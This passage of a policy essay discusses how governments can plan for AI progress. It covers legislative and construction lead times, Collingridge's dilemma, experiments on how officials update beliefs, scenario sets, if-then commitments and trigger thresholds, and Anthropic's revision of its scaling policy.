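| EU duties for high-risk systems, second group | April 2021 | August 2028 | 88 months |

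Even the British unit's basic functions take about twice as long to set up as an eight-month buffer allows, and the EU's enforcement powers took eight times as long as that buffer. Smaller legislatures can also be slow. Illinois enacted a law on audits of AI developers in 2026, but the audits do not begin until 2028.

Legislators build in part of this delay to give companies and regulators time to prepare, and they could shorten that part in an emergency. Construction is harder to speed up. A chip factory usually takes three to five years to start producing, so a European government that began building one in December 2026 to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers would get its first chips between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

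Lead times can also grow after the work has started. The first group of high-risk duties was originally due in August 2026, 64 months after they were proposed, and was then postponed by 16 months. A planner who had allowed only 64 months would have been more than a year short, for political reasons that no measurement of AI could have revealed. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) attributes the proposal to loosen the EU's digital rules to growing geopolitical competition.

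### Collingridge's dilemma

If preparation takes years and warning lasts months, a government has reason to start early, but starting early can also produce the wrong rules. Ojanen and colleagues apply to AI a dilemma named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in the early 1980s. The risks of a technology are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and by then the technology is hard to control.

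A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that an early rule turns out to suit the technology, A the cost of amending it if it doesn't, and E the extra cost of introducing the right rule late, after companies and users have settled into their habits. Acting early is cheaper on average if

(1 − p) × A < E.

Suppose a rule made early has a 30% chance of being right, and acting late would cost an extra £10 million. If amending the rule would cost £10 million, the expected cost of acting early is £7 million, so the government should act early. If amending it would cost £20 million, the expected cost rises to £14 million and the government should wait. A government can therefore justify acting on a poor forecast if it can correct its mistakes cheaply. This comparison leaves out any harm done while the government waits, or by a bad rule before it is amended.

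The AI Act supports both sides. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single intended use. One expert in Ojanen and colleagues' study recalled that the original approach could not handle general-purpose models well. People who prefer to wait can fairly point out that rules written for the AI of 2021 missed the most important development of the next two years.

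People who prefer to start early can reply that the early draft gave legislators a bill to amend. They added separate rules for general-purpose models before passing the Act in 2024, and the powers to enforce those rules took effect less than four years after ChatGPT's release. If the Commission had started from nothing when ChatGPT came out and worked at the same pace, the powers would have taken effect in early 2028. The early draft was wrong, but it still saved about a year and a half. The saving would have been smaller if the Commission could have written a simpler law more quickly after seeing ChatGPT.

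The postponed duties are harder to interpret. The EU may have committed too early to requirements it was not ready to apply, or it may have needed to start sooner because everything took longer than planned. Both could be true of different parts of the law.

Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up. Only about a third expected the EU AI Act's approach to remain suitable as general-purpose models improved. One expert said that the Act had taken years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed. Another rejected the idea that law must lag behind technology, arguing that laws such as the AI Act set out values that new technologies have to respect.

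When the experts rated ways to keep the Act up to date, 84% considered it important to give the authorities enough resources to enforce it, 78% to amend it regularly, and 61% to define AI in a way that does not depend on any one technology. They put more trust in being able to correct the law than in getting its wording right at the start. The panel was small and included very few people from industry, who might have worried more about the cost of rules that keep changing.

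Collingridge's dilemma is most severe when a delay cannot be undone. Open releases are permanent, so E could be enormous for a dangerous model. That is the best argument for Cotra's wish to keep the option of restricting them. Narayanan's main objection is that such restrictions would make governments lose their legitimacy, which is hard to express as a value of A. The transparency that both support avoids most of this difficulty, because a government can easily change a reporting rule that turns out to require the wrong information.

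## Whether better information changes what decision-makers do

The transparency that Cotra and Narayanan both support will help governments prepare only if officials act on what they learn. Advocates of better measurements and advocates of better forecasts both tend to assume that officials will. Researchers have tested this assumption in several experiments, mostly outside AI, and the results depend on which outcome they measured.

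Suppose a minister reads that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. She might change her *belief* about what attackers will be able to do in 2029. She might also change her *preference*, and want stronger defences sooner. Her *decision* changes only if she moves money or staff, and she may not do that if the finance ministry refuses or other business takes up her time.

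### Mayors and reminder letters

The best evidence that information can change decisions comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in late 2016. They randomly invited 881 to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor showed an example letter and presented the results of several trials of such letters. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

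Surveyors phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, 32% of municipalities used tax reminders. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality would use them by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

The session also changed beliefs. The presenter had said that the letters raise tax compliance by 12%. The control group's estimates were off by seven points on average, and attending the session reduced this error by about 1.4 points. Tax officials' estimates improved too, so the mayors had probably passed the information on. However, Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well.

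Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a Brazilian mayor can order them without anyone else's agreement. A three-year national cyber programme is expensive and needs several departments to cooperate. The result therefore applies best to small steps that one official can take, such as commissioning a test of a new AI model. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information also leads governments to adopt costly policies.

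### How officials weigh new evidence

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores. They then showed the officials the result of a real evaluation. On average, officials gave about two-thirds of the weight to their old estimate and one-third to the study when they made a new one. But 28% did not change their estimates, and 15% moved away from the study's result. Rounding may explain some of this, because officials could answer only in fairly large steps.

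How far someone should move depends on how precise the new evidence is. If m is the old estimate and y is the new evidence, a person who follows the rules of probability moves to

m + k(y − m), where k = v/(v + s).

Here v and s are the variances of the old belief and the new evidence. Suppose an official thinks AI's cyber time horizon doubles every eight months, with a standard deviation of two months, and then reads an estimate of four months. If the new estimate has a standard deviation of one month, k is 0.8 and the official should move to 4.8 months. If its standard deviation is four months, k is 0.2 and the official should move only to 7.2 months. Someone who always goes halfway ends up at six months in both cases, underreacting to the precise estimate and overreacting to the imprecise one.

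Officials do make this kind of mistake. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. Respondents said how likely they thought a hypothetical school programme was to have various effects. Vivalt and Coville then showed them results randomly chosen to be better or worse than the respondents expected, with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals.

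Respondents changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news, and paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. Together, these biases could lead them to overestimate an effect by almost 10% and to give a range 31% too narrow. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain, despite knowing less about the programmes. It is hard to say how the bias towards good news would affect AI policy, because faster progress is good news for an official responsible for economic growth but bad news for one responsible for cyber defence.

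Respondents also gave more weight to precision when they saw sample sizes than when they saw the equivalent confidence intervals. An official may therefore learn more from being told that a trend is based on seven AI models than from seeing a shaded band around a curve.

Officials may also miss differences in the quality of evidence. Nakajima (2021) found that US education policymakers preferred large studies from places like their own but had no preference between experiments and observational studies. Officials with the same preferences might give METR's survey about AI and working speed as much weight as its randomised trial.

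The source of advice can matter as much as the estimated result. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect on school enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. That difference is larger than the effect of most such programmes. The choices show the policymakers' preferences, but they might choose differently with a real budget.

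Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured evidence for what they already believed. By contrast, *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) found clear confirmation bias, driven by ideology, among staff of the World Bank and the UK's development ministry. Discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce the bias, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament, four months of discussion barely changed experts' views about extinction. As AI policy becomes more political, the open-mindedness of the officials in Hjort's study becomes a weaker guide to how ministers will respond.

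### Explaining exponential growth

Mayors learned about the measured effects of a policy, but a forecaster has to explain a trend. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested such explanations on Americans recruited online in the second half of March 2020, when US coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. Participants who estimated the case numbers for the previous five days gave figures that rose almost in a straight line, and underestimated the growth by 46%.

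In another study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that the virus spreads faster each day. Their estimates were closer to the true curve than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more (p = 0.019). In a third study, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number of cases 15 days later. Half had to work it out in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the control group's, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). The p-values indicate that the extra support was unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large it was.

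Fifteen days is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase, and the control group had the information to work this out. Telling officials AI's doubling time may therefore not be enough. If a time horizon of 12 hours doubles every four months, a briefing could ask them to write down the horizon after four months (24 hours), eight months (48 hours) and a year (96 hours). This would help them understand what the trend implies but not judge whether it will continue, and if it doesn't, the exercise will have made them more confident in a bad forecast.

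Telling people a date for advanced AI has had much less effect. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a survey experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 US adults. All except a control group read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read an earlier date were generally no more concerned about job losses than those who read a later one. Nor were they more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Taken together, the three messages raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

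According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates also did little to change when respondents thought job losses would happen. If respondents did not believe the forecast, the experiment cannot show what they would want if they did, so it does not establish that the public does not care when AI arrives. Lammers and colleagues did change people's estimates, and support for distancing rose as well, though it helped that the threat was in the news every day and that the remedy clearly addressed it. AI in 2026 is probably somewhere between the two cases, since people can see it improving but disagree about both the danger and the remedy.

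Forecasts can also divide people. The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* summarises a study of how people respond to new temperature projections. Those who firmly believed in man-made climate change updated their beliefs much more when the news was worse than expected than when it was better. Those with weak beliefs did the opposite. If people respond to AI forecasts in the same way, a government that publishes both a fast and a slow projection could widen the gap between worried people and sceptics.

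Present harms may get the public's attention more easily than future ones. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports a study in which over 10,000 people read different accounts of AI's risks. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but participants were still more worried about current problems such as bias and disinformation. The study measured concern, which may not lead to a preference for any particular policy.

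### AI briefings for legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran a trial with an AI think tank, emailing more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email contained expert information about AI policy, a story, or only a description of the think tank. Compared with the description alone, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Engagement meant clicking on links and signing up for or attending a webinar, so the trial measured attention and did not test whether anyone's beliefs, preferences or decisions changed.

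A message that gets attention may still fail to persuade. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. Vivid scenarios like *AI 2027* might also backfire when used to influence officials. Demonstrations like AI Digest's may work differently, because officials can try the system on their own problems. AI Digest lists government departments among its readers, but this too is evidence only of attention.

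### Testing demonstrations and forecasts on officials

None of these trials gave officials a working AI system to try or a forecast of AI capabilities. A trial could do this by randomly assigning officials to see a live demonstration, a projected trend, both, or an ordinary briefing of the same length. It would need separate measures of what they believed, wanted and did:

- *Beliefs.* Officials would give probabilities for events that will be settled within a year, such as whether an open model will complete a particular simulated cyberattack. Researchers could then check whether the officials had become more accurate or only more alarmed.
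- *Preferences.* They would divide a fixed budget among several preparations, so that more money for one meant less for another.
- *Decisions.* Researchers would check official records a year or two later to see whether each official had commissioned a test, written a contingency plan or moved staff.

Researchers registered a trial of this general kind for June 2026, although not specifically with officials. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* randomly assigns participants to one of three video conditions. The planned outcomes include participants' expectations about the labour market, their views on regulation and redistribution, and whether they sign up for training. Signing up is a real choice, but a much easier one than changing a national budget.

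A trial with officials would also need a lot of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from p to q at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

people in each group. To detect an increase from 32% to 42%, the change in the Brazilian trial, they need about 360 per group if everyone attends. If only 38% attend, the difference between the groups shrinks to 3.8 points and they need about 2,400. No national government has that many officials with comparable responsibilities for AI.

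Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, used a design that needs fewer people. He told the Niskanen Center that he met about 75 members of a southern US state legislature and briefed each on four bills he chose at random from 16. This gave him roughly 300 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 900 without, although pairs involving the same legislator are not independent. Researchers could do the same with 16 AI proposals, using demonstrations for some and forecasts for others.

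Researchers would still have to wait for officials to make decisions. If AI time horizons double every four months, those horizons grow 13-fold in 15 months and 64-fold in 24. The AI system used in a demonstration would therefore be obsolete by the time researchers knew whether the demonstration had worked, but they could still learn whether demonstrations are a good way to inform officials.

### Forecasts in government documents

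Governments read research on AI trends. The UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and the European Commission's guidance on general-purpose models both cite work by Epoch AI. This work may have helped the EU decide how much training computation should trigger extra duties for developers. But officials sometimes cite research to support a decision they have already made, so a citation is weak evidence of influence.

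Official bodies also help produce forecasts. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026), whose team includes researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public how AI would affect the US economy. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. The bank's involvement is not evidence that anyone has used these forecasts to set interest rates or plan a budget.

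To trace a forecast's effect on a decision, researchers would need to know what the government planned before it saw the forecast, what it changed afterwards and what reason it recorded at the time. The British cyber plan could be such a case, because AISI sharply cut its estimate of the doubling time soon after ministers published the plan. If ministers brought forward the April 2029 date and officials recorded at the time that the new estimate was the reason, that would be good evidence that a measured trend had changed a national decision.

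## How policymakers can use both

If AISI's new estimate did lead ministers to bring their 2029 date forward, they acted on a measurement and a projection together. Governments can plan to use both by working out which preparations have to start on the basis of a projection, testing their plans against several possible futures, and agreeing in advance which measurement will make them change those plans.

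### Which decisions can wait?

Besides comparing lead time with warning time, a government needs to consider how easily it could undo a decision, because mistakes matter more when they are harder to undo. The table combines both considerations.

| | Takes less time than the warning | Takes more time than the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Wait, or try it now if it is cheap | Start on a projection and correct it later |
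| Hard to undo | Wait for strong evidence | Start the steps that are easy to undo, and fix a trigger for the rest |

A rule requiring AI companies to report incidents can take more than a year to pass but is easy to amend, so a government should start early and correct the details later. A government that has paid for an AI model can publish its weights in a day but can never recall them, so it should wait until it has good evidence that the model is safe. A chip factory is a harder case, because it takes years to build and the government can't get most of the money back. But the government can first choose a site, obtain planning permission and train engineers, which costs much less than the factory and shortens the wait if it later decides to build.

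Governments can also change where a decision falls in the table. They can sometimes shorten the lead time, and they can make a law easier to undo by giving it an expiry date.

### Rules for two kinds of AI

Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, argues in *How I Approach AI Policy* (Ball, 2025) that existing laws and institutions can adapt to large language models, even much better ones. But he also expects a different kind of system, probably first built between 2029 and 2035, that can pursue aims over long periods and learn from experience as people do. He thinks such systems could force governments to rethink almost everything. Nobody knows when they will arrive or what they will be like, so governments have to write rules for today's AI that won't get in the way if the other kind appears.

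Ball demands more confidence in a forecast before using it for public policy than before using it in his own life. Rules are hard to change, and they preserve the assumptions of the people who wrote them. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, a threshold that Ball says was out of date before Newsom vetoed the bill. He prefers measures that are useful whether or not the predicted systems arrive, much like Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures.

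Ball opposed SB 1047 partly because models could not yet reflect on their work, catch mistakes and backtrack, and he publicly committed to changing his position if they learned to. OpenAI then released o1, its first reasoning model. After trying it for a few weeks, he decided that it met his condition, and a year later he supported SB 53, the successor to SB 1047.

This is a good example of someone deciding in advance what would change his mind and then changing it. It also shows how slow the process can be. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, nearly 16 months later. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 15-fold in that time. The delay probably did little harm, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information. A similar delay would matter more for a law meant to prevent a specific attack.

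One reader objected that waiting can also commit a government to a path. Ball expects the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist as its effects grow, so by the time legislators know which policy is wise, they may be unable to pass it. This is a strong objection to waiting for certainty. It supports passing simple, easily amended laws while legislators can still agree on them, though it doesn't show that rushed laws are better.

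The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a broader view of what counts as evidence. Newsom commissioned it after he vetoed SB 1047. Its first author was Rishi Bommasani, who had earlier argued that highly committal policies need strong evidence. He and his co-authors argue that policymakers should use simulations, tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and the history of other technologies, as well as harms already observed. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

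The nuclear example makes the case look easier than it is, because physicists could calculate the force of an explosion from theory and AI forecasters have no comparable theory. But the report's main recommendations work well even when evidence is weak. Its history of the tobacco industry, where companies knew more about the dangers than they told the public, supports requiring AI developers to disclose what they know. Disclosure would be useful even if the most worrying forecasts are wrong, and it would improve the evidence for later decisions. SB 53 drew on the report.

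### Scenarios built from present trends

A government that doesn't trust any single forecast can test its plans against several possible futures. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) gives British departments five. The office built its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and released a complete rewrite in June 2026, with help from AISI.

For the first set, the office's staff chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five that were most varied and informative. The 2026 set keeps these uncertainties, with small changes, and adds a sixth, whether AI replaces workers or helps them. Each of its scenarios has a score from 1 to 5 on each of the six uncertainties.

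The five scenarios start from current trends in AI capability. By 2030, progress has slowed in two, continued in two and accelerated sharply in one. METR's time horizons are one of many sources for the scenarios. The office cautions that time horizons do not directly measure messier work or how quickly people adopt AI.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses measured trends more explicitly. It draws four trajectories from a research review and expert interviews, and gives each a rule for extending METR's trend. The last column of the table applies these rules to GPT-5, which in August 2025 could complete 26-minute software tasks 80% of the time.

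| Trajectory | Rule | 80% time horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 52 minutes |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 12 hours |
| Progress continues | A doubling every seven months | About 135 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | About 47,000 hours |

The last figure is more than 20 years of human work and shouldn't be taken literally. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% relatively arbitrary. AI would reach the level they describe under "Progress accelerates" in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and in 2034 if each took 3% less.

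The paper judged all four trajectories plausible on evidence up to October 2025, but new measurements soon exceeded the plateau in the first, where progress stalls. GPT-5's time horizon at 50% success was 217 minutes, so the paper's rule for this scenario puts the plateau at about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a 12-hour horizon, although METR had changed its tasks between the two measurements. Progress could still stall, but a planner who uses this scenario should now set the plateau higher.

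Neither the British nor the OECD scenarios come with probabilities. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress, so any probabilities might have looked more reliable than they were. But without probabilities, a minister can't calculate which plan is best on average and needs another way to choose.

### Testing a plan

The Government Office for Science suggests that officials ask what each scenario would mean for their own area. For the British cyber response service, the most instructive scenarios are the two with the slowest progress, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", which both score 1 out of 5 for capability. Defences generally keep pace with attackers in Slow Burn, but attackers are generally ahead in Open Frontier, where models that anyone can download have come much closer to the best closed ones. Ministers therefore could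 not work out how large the service should be from a forecast of AI's capability alone, even if the forecast were perfect.

Suppose the service would face at most three major incidents at once in Slow Burn and ten in Open Frontier. The capacity to handle each incident costs £10 million, and each incident beyond the service's capacity does £30 million of damage. Ministers could build for three incidents or for ten. They could also build for three and pay £10 million for an option to expand later, for example by agreeing terms with contractors and training reserve staff. A plan's *regret* in a scenario is how much more it costs than the best plan for that scenario.

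| Plan | Cost in Slow Burn | Cost in Open Frontier | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build for three | £30 million | £240 million | £140 million |
| Build for ten | £100 million | £100 million | £70 million |
| Build for three, with an option to expand | £40 million | £110 million | £10 million |

In both scenarios, the option costs slightly more than the cheapest plan. A minister could choose it whether they think the scenarios are equally likely or can't say how likely they are. The numbers are invented, and the result could reverse if the option cost more.

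The option works only if ministers use it in time. If the service expands too late, the third plan costs £250 million in Open Frontier, more than any other result in the table. Ministers also need to watch a measurement that can distinguish Slow Burn from Open Frontier. The lag between open and closed models might do this, but a cyber time horizon would not.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains how companies or regulators could agree in advance when to act. If an AI model has a specified dangerous capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, the developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model until they are ready.

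His main example is a model that can advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The tripwire is a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, that the model's advice would let this person carry out a catastrophic attack. If a model reached this tripwire, its developer could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

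Nobody can test this directly, so Karnofsky describes several substitutes. The most realistic is a laboratory study in which volunteers attempt similar but harmless work. A cheaper approach is to have a human expert advise volunteers, then ask the model the questions the volunteers found hardest. The cheapest is an ordinary knowledge test. A model that does badly on it is unlikely to be a useful adviser, but one that does well may still be unable to guide someone through the practical work.

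People who disagree about whether or when AI will gain a particular capability can still agree to require certain protections if it does. Those who expect the capability soon also expect to need the protections soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might warrant such a commitment.

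If-then commitments work best for a few sudden disasters that protections can prevent. Karnofsky thinks that when a harm builds up through many small incidents, governments may do better to watch and react. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of AI's harms to come from its gradual spread, so these commitments would cover only part of what they want governments to manage.

### Where to set a trigger

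A government that uses a trigger based on what AI can do now still needs to forecast if its response takes time. It has to set the trigger below the capability level that matters, and only the trend in capabilities can show how far below. Karnofsky recommends such a buffer, so that protections begin when tests suggest the capability is fairly near, but he does not say how large it should be.

For a capability that grows exponentially, the calculation is simple. Let C be the level that matters, L the lead time and D the doubling time. A capability at level T when the preparation starts will have grown to T × 2^(L/D) when the preparation is ready. For this to be no more than C, the trigger can be at most

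T = C / 2^(L/D).

Suppose the level that matters is a time horizon of 40 hours and preparation takes 12 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, the trigger has to be at one-eighth of that level, or five hours. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger can be at about 30%, or 12 hours. The table gives the trigger as a share of C for other lead times.

| Lead time | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
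|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 39 months | 0.1% | 2% |

Planners' estimates of the doubling time will be somewhat wrong. If they need a lead time of L months and assume a doubling time of D′ when the true value is D, they will get L × D/D′ months of warning. With a 12-month lead time, planners who assume seven months when the truth is four get just under seven months of warning and finish about five months late. If they assume four months when the truth is seven, they get 21 months and finish nine months early. They should assume the faster trend if going five months without protection would be worse than paying for nine months of protection before it is needed.

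New models also raise the horizon in jumps. If the first model past the trigger has twice the horizon the trigger requires, the government has one doubling time less to prepare. A cautious planner would add a doubling time to the lead time.

Triggers are little use for preparations that take as long as the British cyber plan. The plan has a 39-month lead time, so to finish it by the time AI reaches the 40-hour level, the trigger would have to be set at about three minutes on the faster trend or 50 minutes on the slower one. AI had passed both on METR's tasks by August 2025, so ministers using either trigger would start immediately. But if they first completed the cheap early steps and cut the remaining lead time to 12 months, a trigger of five to 12 hours would be useful again.

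### The Thames flood plan

London's flood planners already work this way. After the North Sea flood of 1953, Britain took nearly 30 years to bring the Thames Barrier into operation. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, adopted in 2012, therefore sets out decades in advance when the government will have to decide what comes next. It is based on a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 but includes options for up to 2.7 metres.

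The planners worked backwards from the level at which each defence would become inadequate. They expect London to need an improved or new barrier by about 2070, so the government has to choose one by about 2040. Until then it can maintain and raise the existing defences, which would be worthwhile under any of the options. The agency regularly reviews the plan and monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Barrier closes. If the sea rises faster than expected, the decisions have to be made earlier. A 2023 update moved the deadline for raising defences in inner London from 2065 to 2050.

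The plan is a good precedent for separating the decisions that can wait from the work that can't, but its triggers are much easier to set than those for AI. If the sea rises by five millimetres a year, it rises 15 centimetres during a 30-year project, so the trigger has to be 15 centimetres below the level that matters. If it rises twice as fast, the trigger has to be 30 centimetres below. With exponential growth, a similar error in the rate can change the trigger by a factor of ten or more. The people who measure sea level also have no commercial stake in the reading, whereas an AI developer may lose a product launch if a test shows that its model is too capable.

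### When a company rewrites its trigger

AI companies have a stake in the results of their own measurements, and they can change their commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in February 2026.

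Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. By then he worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite. His first reason was competition. He thinks some rivals would treat one company's pause as an opportunity, so the pause would slow the more careful developer without making anyone safer.

His second reason is that a pause might look like a false alarm. Karnofsky had once imagined a clear line that a company would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough to persuade governments. He now expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone" where they can prove neither safety nor danger. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

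The pledge also put pressure on the people measuring capabilities, because declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to make a very costly pause or slowdown. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Perhaps the most useful lesson for governments is that an organisation's measurements deserve less trust the more it would lose by reporting that a threshold had been reached.

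One critic, commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. He said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions and had written about escape clauses from the start. His 2024 paper does suggest that companies could stop following their commitments if a less careful rival was about to overtake them. But many people understood the pledge as firm, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

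In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they reacted badly to the change at first but later came to see it more positively. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without offering anything in return. By July 2026, Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4.

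The episode is strong evidence against relying on a company's voluntary trigger when the response would badly hurt the company. It is weaker evidence against triggers that start a government's own preparations. For example, a rise in AI's cyber time horizon could require a ministry to hire responders, and neither AISI nor the ministry would lose sales. For duties on companies, a law is harder to change than a company policy, although legislators also change their minds, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk rules. Governments can make such reversals less likely by having someone other than the developer take the measurements and by requiring public reasons and a notice period for any change.

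Policymakers can also choose a feasible response. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to *jailbreak*, that is, to trick into giving forbidden help with weapons. That goal was ambitious but achievable, and it gave many teams a reason to cooperate. The company made much less progress towards the next level, which people generally took to mean protecting its models against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no way to do that within two years without pausing development or coming close to it. A trigger is therefore more likely to survive if the work it requires is feasible, even if that work is large.

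### When tests reach their ceiling

A trigger is useless if the test can't measure the level it is set at. METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A trigger at 16 hours gives 12 months' warning of a 128-hour horizon if horizons double every four months, but only of a horizon of about 52 hours if they double every seven. If a danger begins at 167 hours, or one working month, a trigger set 12 months ahead would be at 21 or 51 hours, depending on the doubling rate, and METR couldn't reliably tell whether a model had reached either.

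Policymakers can decide beforehand how to treat an unclear test result. In 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections when it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. A government could likewise treat a trigger as reached once the best models always pass the test for it. This will sometimes cause a false alarm, so it suits cheap responses better than expensive ones.

In Karnofsky's series of tests, once models do well on the knowledge test, evaluators can move on to laboratory studies with volunteers, which are slower and more expensive but harder to pass. Evaluators need to prepare these studies before the knowledge test stops working, and preparation can take months. AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, took five months to build. An official who waits for one benchmark to fail before funding its replacement will have a gap in the measurements just when progress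 is fastest.

### Who chooses the scenarios?

Anyone who writes scenarios can make a policy look good by leaving out the futures in which it fails. Nothing suggests that the British office did this on purpose, but its choices affect which futures a plan is tested against. Even the lowest capability score in *AI Scenarios 2030* describes AI substantially more capable than today's, so a British department relying on it would not test its plan against a plateau, which the OECD set includes.

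The British set also leaves out a future that many sceptics consider likely, in which AI is highly capable but not widely used. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, but acknowledges that it might not. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this future. A jobs programme that did well in all five scenarios might still be wasteful if most employers were slow to adopt very capable AI.

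The office added one scenario, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That is a reasonable aim, but it is another reason not to estimate probabilities by counting scenarios. Progress slows in two of the five scenarios, but that does not mean the chance of a slowdown is 40%.

A department can best avoid choosing only tests that its plan will pass by letting other people choose some of them. It could use both the British and the OECD scenarios, and ask one critic who expects faster progress and another who expects slower adoption to describe a future in which the plan would fail. If they can only describe futures that nobody finds plausible, the department has some evidence that the plan is robust. If they easily find a plausible one, the department can look for an early sign of that future and use it as a trigger for revising the plan. The Government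 Office for Science has made such challenges easier by publishing its full method and encouraging departments to write more specific scenarios for their own areas.

### Measures both camps accept

In November 2025, the magazine *Asterisk* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by people behind both works. They still disagreed about how soon AI would match people across the board. But they agreed that AI this capable would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future, and that AI would be a fairly normal one until then. They also agreed that AI would probably soon reach the ceiling of most existing benchmarks but might still fail at mundane tasks.

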